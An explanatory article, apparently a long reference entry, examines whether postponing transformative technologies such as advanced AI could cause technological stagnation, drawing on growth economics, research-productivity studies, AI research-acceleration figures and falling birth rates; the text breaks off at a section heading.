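# Technological stagnation and civilizational decline as risks of postponing transformative technology

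## What does postponing a technology mean, and why might it lead to stagnation?

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technology advances little or not at all. Economists mostly study it as something that societies don't choose. It also comes up in the study of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that humanity postpone its most powerful technologies for decades, centuries or longer, to make them safe or to decide what it wants from them. One objection is that while a civilization waits, its research could slow, its population could shrink and its institutions could become rigid, leaving it less able to deal with wars, pandemics and other hazards.

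Deferral means deliberately postponing a technology's development or use, with or without a fixed end date. The debate is about transformative technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The two main proposals are a long period of moral reflection and a halt to advanced AI.

### The long reflection

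The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity is safe and works out its values before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord are its best-known advocates. In interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill notes that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and infers that people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as abominable. A civilization that spread through the galaxy before examining its values would spread its moral mistakes too.

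The proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guesses centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, suggested thousands or millions of years, according to the entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In another that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he said perhaps a million years. He considers even that short, because it is at most 0.2% of the half a billion to a billion years Earth has left. All these figures are guesses,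 and MacAskill scales his to the length of the future, not to any estimate of how long the inquiry would take.

Ord writes that progress in most areas "would not be put on hold" during this time, and he compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. MichaelA reads the proposal as ruling out only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. MacAskill pictures a society with far greater technological power than today's, perhaps one where AI systems supply arguments in moral philosophy and people make the final judgement. In that picture, humanity has already built its transformative technologies and postpones only some uses of them.

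The long reflection would also begin late. Ord places it second of three phases for humanity, after reaching existential security and before achieving its potential. *What is existential security?* quotes him describing existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". MacAskill likewise wants the risk of extinction close to zero before the reflection begins. This matters because even a steady risk of 1% a century would give a civilization only about 100 more centuries on average. MichaelA thought nobody had explained in detail how humanity could keep the risk low enough for the whole period.

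Critics doubt that the phases can come in this order. The economist Robin Hanson (2021) rejects the proposal outright in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. According to the EA Forum entry, he and the blogger Felix Stocker object that removing almost all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, the same decisions the reflection is supposed to prepare for. If they are right, humanity would have to do part of its reflecting while still in danger.

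### A halt to advanced AI

A halt to advanced AI would begin immediately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the 2023 *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that a moratorium on new large training runs (the computations that produce AI models) needs to be "indefinite and worldwide". In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that using anything like current methods to build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction.

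Yudkowsky and Soares do not think an indefinite ban on AI development can be permanent. Under the heading *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* on the book's website, they write that humanity will eventually need some other "off-ramp". Given enough time, they expect researchers to find much more efficient ways of creating AI, or a rogue actor to get around the ban. They point to biotechnology, which is also maturing, and add in the site's questions and answers on *Chapter 13* that smarter humans could help solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). Their plan therefore depends on continued progress in other fields while AI development is halted.

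Yudkowsky and Soares's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* offers only first-draft measures for doing so. Their institute's governance team has since worked out a fuller treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require its approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

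The treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that pace it would fall by a factor of almost 60,000 in ten years, so monitoring data centres would eventually not be enough. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and they hope the damage to research outside AI would be negligible.

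The treaty has conditions for ending but no end date. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest include an alignment field with a record of several years of solved problems, an established consensus on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades and warn that five years might not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Halt", which would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, and says the research needed could also take decades. Both are indefinite pauses, meaning halts with no fixed, predictable end.

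The long reflection would begin only after humanity had become safe, whereas an AI halt would be a wait intended to make humanity safe from one danger while nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other present hazards remained. A halt would also give up the development of a technology, whereas the long reflection would give up only certain uses. For both reasons, the worry about stagnation applies more directly to a halt, even though its advocates speak of decades and advocates of the long reflection speak of centuries or millennia.

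### Stagnation, decline and collapse

Stagnation in the strict sense means little or no technological advance over a long period, without a collapse. Slower advance does not qualify. If output per person grows at 1% a year instead of 2%, it still doubles, though in about 70 years rather than 35. Decline is a lasting fall in population, knowledge, or the capacity to produce and govern. Collapse is decline that happens within years or decades and is severe enough to break up a society's central institutions. One condition can lead to another, but does not have to. A society can stagnate for centuries with a stable population, and a shrinking population can keep inventing.

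The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of existential risk, included stagnation and collapse in his classifications of humanity's possible futures. In 2002 he used the term "crunches" for futures in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop much further. One of his examples was a misguided world government, or some other static social order, that stops technological progress. In 2009 he sorted long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau, and a "posthuman" condition far beyond present human capacities. On a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state. Under recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds. Bostrom thought recurrent collapse was less likely over longer periods, because civilization would have to stay within a narrow range of development the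 whole time, without dying out or advancing beyond it.

In 2013 Bostrom listed "permanent stagnation" as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, and included in it a plateau, recurrent collapse, and a single collapse without recovery. He judged stagnation against technological maturity, which he defined as a level of productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved" (quoted by MichaelA). On this view, a humanity that survives but never reaches that level has lost most of what it could have had.

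Bostrom's label covers collapse as well as stagnation in the strict sense, but only if the condition never ends. A thousand years of stagnation followed by a recovery would not be an existential catastrophe in his sense, though another catastrophe could strike during those years. If a technology were necessary for reaching maturity, postponing it forever would be an existential catastrophe by definition, even if civilization remained peaceful and comfortable. Ord, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Soares all intend the wait to end, so the dispute with them is over what would happen in the meantime and whether the wait would actually end.

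### The objection in four premises

The case against a long deferral runs as follows.

1. Deferral of a transformative technology lasts a long time, from decades to many millennia.
2. During that time technological progress stalls, because research yields less, because the population shrinks, or because institutions lose their ability to change.
3. A stalled civilization goes on facing hazards that could destroy it or throw it back.
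4. The deferred technology might have removed those hazards, or might have set progress going again.

Postponing a technology is therefore risky in itself, and the risk grows the longer the delay lasts. Postponement may still be the right choice, because the technology may be more dangerous than the delay.

Advocates of the long reflection accept premise 1 but reject premise 3, because they would not begin the reflection until the hazards were almost gone. Advocates of an AI halt can't make that argument, but they can reply that a few decades are too short for progress to stall, that research outside AI would continue, and that premise 4 counts the technology's benefits but not the chance that it kills everyone. The reply about time depends on how likely the halt is to end on schedule. Premise 2 also depends on the length of the delay, since falling birth rates would hardly matter to a 20-year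 pause but could decide the outcome of a 500-year one.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized the objection in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his account of an online debate about pausing AI: "If we never get AI, I expect the future to be short and grim." He thought it most likely that people would kill themselves off with synthetic biology. If they didn't, he expected economic and technological stagnation, rising illiberalism, collapsing fertility and genetic decline to impoverish the world and speed the decay of its institutions. He gave humanity without AI at least a 50% chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years, and put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

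The 20% figure is the chance of destruction, while the 50% figure also includes an impoverishment from which people might recover. Both are personal estimates that aren't based on a model. The social trends on Alexander's list are also weaker evidence than they seem, because slower progress is not the same as decline, and illiberal governments have presided over rapid growth in the Soviet Union and, since the early 1980s, in China.

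Alexander thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of social collapse, so he did not conclude that AI should come as fast as possible. A 50% chance spread evenly over a century comes to about 7% in any ten years, and he expected the social trends to take a few generations to reach crisis level. He also did not expect a century without AI. When he assumed drastic limits on computing power in a forecasting tool, the latest arrival date he could produce was 2070.

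He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether there is another way out. Genetic enhancement was the only other technology he knew of that could change humanity's position as much as AI, and he thought it would be even easier to ban. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on biotechnology and smarter humans, but a world cautious enough to stop AI for decades might well stop human enhancement too, which would rule out their alternative.

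### One technology held back, or technology slowing in general

Arguments about deferral and stagnation often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Restriction.** A society holds back one technology and leaves the rest alone. States have banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and technology as a whole kept advancing.
- **Unchosen slowdown.** Technology in general slows although nobody decided that it should, for instance because each new discovery takes more researchers than the last.
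- **Induced slowdown.** Technology in general slows because a society held one technology back.

Premise 2 is easiest to defend with evidence of a slowdown that nobody chose, and most of the available evidence is of that kind. Suppose economists show that research productivity, the rate of technological advance divided by the research effort that produces it, has fallen for decades. Postponement cannot have caused the fall, because laboratories were free to pursue powerful technologies throughout that period. The only way to detect a slowdown caused by postponement is to compare how fast other fields would advance with and without the postponed technology.

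The risk that deferral adds is the chance of stagnation if humanity defers the technology minus the chance if it does not. Evidence of a slowdown that nobody chose may raise both chances without changing the difference between them. For example, if the chance of stagnation were 40% either way, deferral would add no risk.

A halt to AI could raise p₁. Unlike cloning and refrigerants, AI is a research tool in many fields, and scientists would have to do without better versions of it. Enforcement could also spread. Alexander points out that as hardware and training methods improve, governments would have to restrict more and more ordinary computers or accept that someone will build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to prevent this by stopping research that makes training cheaper, which would spare consumer machines but restrict a field of science. They hope the damage elsewhere will be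 negligible, which amounts to forecasting no induced slowdown, but they give no estimate for that forecast. Some effects would instead lower p₁, since people and money leaving AI would go into other work.

Deferral can still be harmful when the slowdown is unchosen. If progress is failing for other reasons and the deferred technology would have revived it, then p₀ is low and p₁ is high even though deferral did not cause the failure. Alexander's argument mostly takes this form. The trends he fears are already under way, and he expects technology to overturn them before they reach a crisis. Such an argument needs evidence that the technology would work as a remedy, which records of falling birth rates or falling research productivity cannot provide.

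## Would research slow down if a powerful technology were held back?

Economists use an equation called the idea production function to relate the speed at which technology improves to the amount of research people do and how far technology has already advanced. The equation also shows how much research a society must do to keep technology advancing at a steady rate. A society that deferred AI would have to do that research without further improvements in AI.

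### The idea production function

Let A be the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Let S be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Then:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much growth increases when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

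The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects new progress. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year forever. If β is above 0, each percentage gain is harder to achieve than the last. One reason to expect this is that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and another is that their successors have more to learn before they can add anything. Better instruments and computers make progress easier, and β measures the net effect.

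If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology doubles, the term A^(−β) falls to an eighth, so the same researchers produce an eighth of the growth. Restoring the old rate takes eight times as many researchers.

The long-run rate follows from the same reasoning. Growth can stay constant only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. These two rates have to cancel out, which gives:

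long-run growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) ÷ β

If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort growing by 3% a year produces technological growth of 1% a year. If research effort stops growing, the long-run rate of technological growth is zero, however many researchers there are.

Better education does not remove this limit. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that giving every researcher 20 years of schooling raises their productivity by a fixed amount, and only once. He attributes more than 80% of US growth since 1950 to rising education, better use of workers and capital, and a rising share of people in research, and only about 20% to population growth. None of the first three can rise without limit, so he thinks growth in the leading economies could slow markedly even if nobody holds any technology back. Bringing more talented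 people in China and India into research, along with women whom barriers have kept out of invention, could postpone the slowdown.

### Evidence that research productivity has fallen

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; revised version published in the *American Economic Review*, 2020) ran the best-known test of whether β is above 0. They calculated research productivity for several technologies, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. If β were 0, research productivity would stay constant. To measure research effort, they divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

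Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is steady growth of about 35% a year. The research effort behind each doubling was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. The figure depends on whose research one counts, but the most cautious count still gave an eightfold rise.

Farming showed a similar pattern. Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better corn and soybean seed grew about 23-fold, but yields did not grow any faster. Cotton was a partial exception, because its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year when Bloom and colleagues also counted research on crop protection.

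In medicine, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat, reaching a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. That figure had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier for a time before it becomes harder.

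Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Most of the fall in productivity reflects rising effort, since growth fell by less than half.

The 2017 paper puts β at 3.4 for the whole economy, and Jones's later review rounds it to about 3. For chips, β is only 0.2, meaning that each percentage gain in chip density made the next one only slightly harder. Research productivity in chips still fell faster than in the economy as a whole because the industry expanded its research so quickly. For corn, β is between 4.5 and 7.2. All these estimates assume that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, λ is lower and the same data imply a smaller β.

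### What constant research effort would produce

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill illustrates diminishing returns with a simple example in which each doubling of the level of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. If a society keeps its research effort constant and one doubling takes 10 years, the next four take 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 years. The five doublings take 3,410 years in total, and the last accounts for about three-quarters of that time.

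This corresponds to a β of 2, because with λ at 1 each doubling takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before. MacAskill's factor of four is conservative compared with the economy-wide estimates, because a β of 3 gives a factor of eight and a β of 3.4 gives more than ten. For chips, the β of 0.2 gives a factor of only 1.15.

The equation also shows how soon the slowdown would happen. The table below assumes that research effort stops growing today, that technology is advancing at 1.5% a year (roughly the average total factor productivity growth in Bloom and colleagues' data), and that λ is 1 and β is 3.

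| Years after research effort stops growing | Annual growth of technology | Technology, as a multiple of today's level | The same, had growth stayed at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.46% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.27% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 0.06% | 2.9 | about 1,800 |

After 20 years, growth has roughly halved, but the level of technology is only about 8% below where it would have been, so a pause of that length does little harm through this mechanism. After 500 years, technology is advancing so slowly that the society is stagnant in any ordinary sense. Under the equation, growth keeps slowing but never reaches zero.

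The figures for centuries ahead deserve little confidence. The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that small errors in growth models matter more the further ahead one looks. He adds that even if economists fully understood what caused the industrial revolution, they would have no reason to assume that a future leap in productivity must happen the same way. He quotes a 2020 paper in which Jones himself says that such results are not a forecast, and that AI could keep living standards growing.

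### Measurement and new fields

Several objections concern the data. Total factor productivity cannot be observed directly, so economists calculate it from a model. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that the result depends on how the model treats education, wages and the misallocation of resources. Official statistics also give little weight to free services, such as search engines. If the statistics miss much more growth now than they did in the 1930s, research productivity has fallen less than it appears.

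Undercounting growth would have to be enormous to explain the whole fall in research productivity by itself. If the statistics captured all growth in the 1930s and capture only half of it now, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Chess programs improve through the work of their own developers, but also through faster computers and discoveries elsewhere in computer science. Erdil and colleagues found that models using measures of research effort often fit the data no better than models that assume effort has no effect. Since research surely has some effect, this result means that an estimate of β for a particular field may be little more than a guess.

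Another objection is that new fields make discovery easy again. Improvements to propeller aircraft may run out, but jet engines then offer new ones. Erdil and colleagues describe a small example in Stockfish, an open-source chess program that improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection, which is why they measured the whole economy as well as single industries. Gains from new fields should appear in the economy-wide figure even if research in each field gets harder over time. Antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived after 1930, yet economy-wide research productivity still fell. Their choice of industries is more open to criticism, because they could include only those where they could match a technology with the research behind it. They therefore left out the falling price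 of light, which depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes. A new field would help most with technologies that, like lighting, draw on several fields.

Economists estimated β from a period in which major new fields kept appearing and societies were mostly free to develop them. If a society closes off the most productive new field, progress could slow faster than those estimates imply. Nobody has measured how much faster, since no modern society has held back a technology with so many uses in research.

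### Are ideas the bottleneck?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion itself in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth. Growth also depends on regulation, competition and other influences, so it could stay flat while ideas become more plentiful. They instead measured ideas using patents, linking US patent records to census data on all private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021.

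One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, when a firm increased its R&D spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6%. By the 2010s, the same increase in spending came with a 4.8% rise in patents. Growth in a firm's patents also predicted growth in its sales per worker about as well at the end of the period as at the start. The growth that patents could not explain declined.

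Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Many discoveries never become patents, possibly including those that matter most for growth. Fort and colleagues' estimates also do not establish that the extra R&D caused the extra patents.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement, and they write that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* doubted that this was the right benchmark. Fort and colleagues count individual patents. If each patent adds the same amount to A, a rising number of patents per researcher means that β is below 1, but it could still be above 0. In that case, constant percentage growth would still require more and more research, but the amount would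 rise more slowly than a β of 3 implies. With constant research effort, the growth rate would take about 133 years to halve if β were 0.5, compared with 22 years if β were 3.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The productivity gain from an extra dollar of R&D rose sharply, even as growth across the economy disappointed. The paper attributes this combination to innovations becoming obsolete faster and firms' technologies competing more directly. A firm can gain a great deal from a discovery that mainly takes business from a rival, while the economy gains much less.

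These findings complicate the case against deferral. If growth is slow because of regulation or rivalry between firms, it could stay slow even when ideas are plentiful, but adding researchers, whether human or AI, would do less to restore it. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, applies this point to the hope that AI will act as an army of researchers. On that view, stagnation remains possible, but holding back AI would sacrifice less growth, because AI would not have removed the main obstacle.

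### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, uses citations to measure how disruptive about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents were, on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it but not the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. It scores close to −1 if later papers cite both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field examined. Patents showed a similar fall from 1980 to 2010.

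Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline comes from the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show later papers citing that paper's predecessors, so the paper automatically scores 1 once anyone cites it. Such records are more common among older papers, often because the database failed to capture their references. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk have answered that a decline remains after they allow for these records.

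Even if Park and colleagues are right, their finding adds little to the case for stagnation. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed roughly constant while the total number grew enormously. This resembles the pattern in Bloom and colleagues' data, where growing effort produces a steady flow of important results. Citation habits have also changed, and the index can't distinguish that from a change in the science itself.

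### AI as a source of research effort

All these estimates come from a time when people did nearly all research. In the idea production function, an AI system that does a researcher's work adds to S, and the number of computer chips can grow much faster than the number of people. Jones writes that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas. AI is therefore the most direct remedy for falling research productivity, provided that a shortage of ideas is what limits growth.

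AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) are speeding up the company's work and where they remain unreliable. The agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

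According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the work researchers handed over, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Even so, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

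The AI company Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The companies' figures cover research on AI itself, which an AI halt would stop. Much of that work is software, which an agent can test within minutes. A biologist may have to wait months for an experiment, and generating hypotheses faster does not shorten the wait. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much research in medicine or energy would slow without better AI.

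Mathematics gives clearer evidence from outside AI. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, The Decoder reported. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. The solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, which businesses use to plan production and transport, and its number of steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. AI can therefore already make discoveries that generations of specialists had failed to make, at least where a proof can settle the question without an experiment.

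### A freeze and a ban

How much a halt would slow research depends on whether people could keep using existing AI. A freeze would stop the development of more capable systems but leave present ones in use, while a ban would withdraw those as well. The cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose applies to developing new models, so on its own it would produce a freeze.

A freeze in late 2026 would leave scientists with much more capable tools than a freeze in 2023 would have, including systems that solve open problems in mathematics and complete hours of research unaided. Many fields have barely begun to reorganize their work around such tools, so the gains could continue for years after the freeze began.

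A single improvement in tools raises the level of technology but does not stop growth from slowing. Suppose existing AI doubles effective research effort, which then stays constant, and the table's other assumptions hold. Growth jumps from 1.5% to 3% a year, but a century later it has fallen to 0.30%, compared with 0.27% without the AI. Technology has by then reached 2.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.8 times without the AI. Even a tenfold increase in effort would leave growth at 0.33% after a century, with technology at 3.6 times its starting level.

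Research effort could still grow under a freeze on AI capability if a society kept building chips and running more copies of existing models. With β at 3, growth of 1.5% a year requires research effort to rise by 4.5% a year, or about 90-fold in a century. More chips could plausibly supply that increase if AI systems can do most kinds of research. Over 500 years, the same rate would require about six billion times today's effort, which no supply of chips or electricity on Earth is likely to support.

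The number of people could limit research much earlier. If every project still needs a person to choose the question and judge the answer, as the longer tasks at OpenAI suggest, additional copies of an AI system would eventually wait for human attention. In laboratory sciences, they would also wait for equipment and experiments.

An agent that can do research in chemistry or mathematics can often do AI research too. To enforce the research ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty, a coalition would therefore have to monitor how people use existing agents, and might limit the number of copies. A freeze on AI development could then become a partial ban on using existing agents.

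Banning AI tools already in use would slow research more from the start. If the tools had doubled effective research effort, withdrawing them would halve technological growth at first and eventually leave technology about 21% below the level it would have reached with them. Laboratories would also have to rebuild skills and routines. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams no longer hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work.

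Even so, a ban would return research to roughly the conditions of the early 2020s, when technology was still advancing. Any further growth in research effort would have to come from a larger population or a larger share of people doing research. A 20-year ban would mean 20 years of slower progress, which is well short of stagnation. Under a freeze, substantial progress could probably continue for several decades, and perhaps for a century if AI can take over most research work. The argument from research productivity is much stronger against a deferral of many centuries. In that case, it is strong if β is near 3 but considerably weaker if β is below 1, as the patent evidence suggests.

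## Would falling birth rates bring technological progress to an end?

With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps advancing, though more and more slowly. But in most of the world, women now have too few children to keep the population constant. If the number of researchers shrinks along with the population, the idea production function implies that technology approaches a ceiling.

### Birth rates and population forecasts

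The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. At replacement level, each generation is as large as the last. In rich countries, replacement level is about 2.1 children per woman, because women give birth to about 105 boys for every 100 girls and a few girls die before they can have children.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the UN report estimated world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. In September 2026, the United Nations still presented this revision as its flagship report.

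In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick circulated a newer, lower estimate in "Terra Incognita" (summarized in Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They put the replacement level for the whole world at about 2.2 births per woman, since more children die in poor countries, and conclude that humanity has probably just fallen below it. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does. When they separated the trend shared by 236 countries from each country's own trend, the country's own trend pointed down in 219 cases and had levelled off in none. Recent data from 37 countries showed 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

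Singapore's fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, from 1.24 a decade earlier, even though its government spends billions of dollars on incentives for parents. South Korea's is about 0.8 after two years of increases. Fertility has also fallen in middle-income countries. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Thailand has lower fertility than Europe, and Mexico City has lower fertility than Tokyo. The UN expects China's population to shrink from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

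At 1.5 children per woman, compared with a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about 71% (1.5 ÷ 2.1) as large as the last. This decline compounds, so after ten generations, the newest is about 3.5% as large as the original. The table assumes that a generation lasts 30 years.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | After 3 generations (90 years) | After 10 generations (300 years) |
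|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 63% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 36% | 3.5% |
| 1.2 | 57% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 6% | 0.006% |

Total population starts to fall later than the number of births, because the large generations born earlier are still alive and many of their members have yet to have children. Because of this effect, which demographers call population momentum, world population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement.

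### Jones's ceiling on technology

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what a shrinking population does to the idea production function. He assumes that a fixed share of people find new ideas, so research effort falls at the same rate as the population. Call that rate η (eta), and let g be the growth rate of technology at the start, when technology stands at A₀. After t years, with fewer researchers and more advanced technology, the idea production function gives:

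growth rate of A = g × e^(−ληt) × (A/A₀)^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by (A/A₀)^β collects everything that depends on technology on the left and leaves only time on the right. Adding up the growth from today to year t (integrating) then gives:

[(A/A₀)^β − 1] ÷ β = g × (1 − e^(−ληt)) ÷ (λη)

Solving for A:

A = A₀ × [1 + (βg/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As the years pass, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, and technology approaches a fixed level:

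ceiling = A₀ × (1 + βg/λη)^(1/β)

If β is 3, the economy-wide estimate, λ is 1, and g and η are both 1% a year, then βg/λη is 3 and the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Technology then never rises more than 59% above its present level. A population decline of 1% a year corresponds to about 1.55 children per woman and is close to the average rate at which the UN expects China's population to shrink this century.

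The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks at a steady rate can do only a finite amount of work. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the total years of life lived from now on will equal what a population that stayed at today's size would live in a century. When λ is 1, the shrinking population can therefore advance technology exactly as far as the constant one would in 100 years.

The dispute over β matters less here than it did for a constant population. With a constant number of researchers, a low β lets progress continue, but if the number keeps falling, technology reaches a ceiling whatever the value of β. Bloom and colleagues' data also fit a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2, which puts the ceiling 91% above today's level. If β is 0.5, within the range the patent evidence allows, technology can rise by 125%. Even if ideas do not get harder to find at all (β = 0), it can rise by only about 170%.

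Some economists have suggested that incomes could keep rising anyway, since fewer people would share the same buildings and machines. Jones replies that this would happen only if the population fell faster than capital wears out. Each year, populations shrink by perhaps 1% or less, while capital loses 3% to 5% or more of its value. Jones leaves out the possibility that people forget what earlier generations knew. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards in a shrinking society would eventually fall.

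### The empty planet and the expanding cosmos

Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet". Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. The alternative is an "expanding cosmos", in which a growing population keeps finding enough ideas for technology to advance at a steady rate.

In a fuller version of the model, people choose how to divide their time between work and raising children. Parents consider what children mean to them, but not the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. A government could help, for example by subsidizing childbearing.

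Jones found that such a policy can come too late. The ideas that additional people would contribute are worth a lot while technology is advancing quickly, but almost nothing once progress has nearly stopped. In his calibration, the best policy leads to the expanding cosmos only if society adopts it before technological growth falls to about 0.1% a year, and otherwise ends in the empty planet. In the worked example above, growth reaches 0.1% after about 120 years of decline.

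This trap depends on preferences, not on a physical limit. A very small population could still choose to grow, but Jones finds that, with the preferences he assumes, its members would not think the effort worthwhile. The threshold also changes with the numbers he puts into the model. In one variant with weaker benefits from ideas, the expanding cosmos is never the best outcome, however early the government acts.

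Besides AI, Jones names two developments that could prevent the empty planet. Medicine could reduce deaths so far that the population grows despite low fertility, or groups with many children could come to outnumber the rest.

### Thirty billion more births

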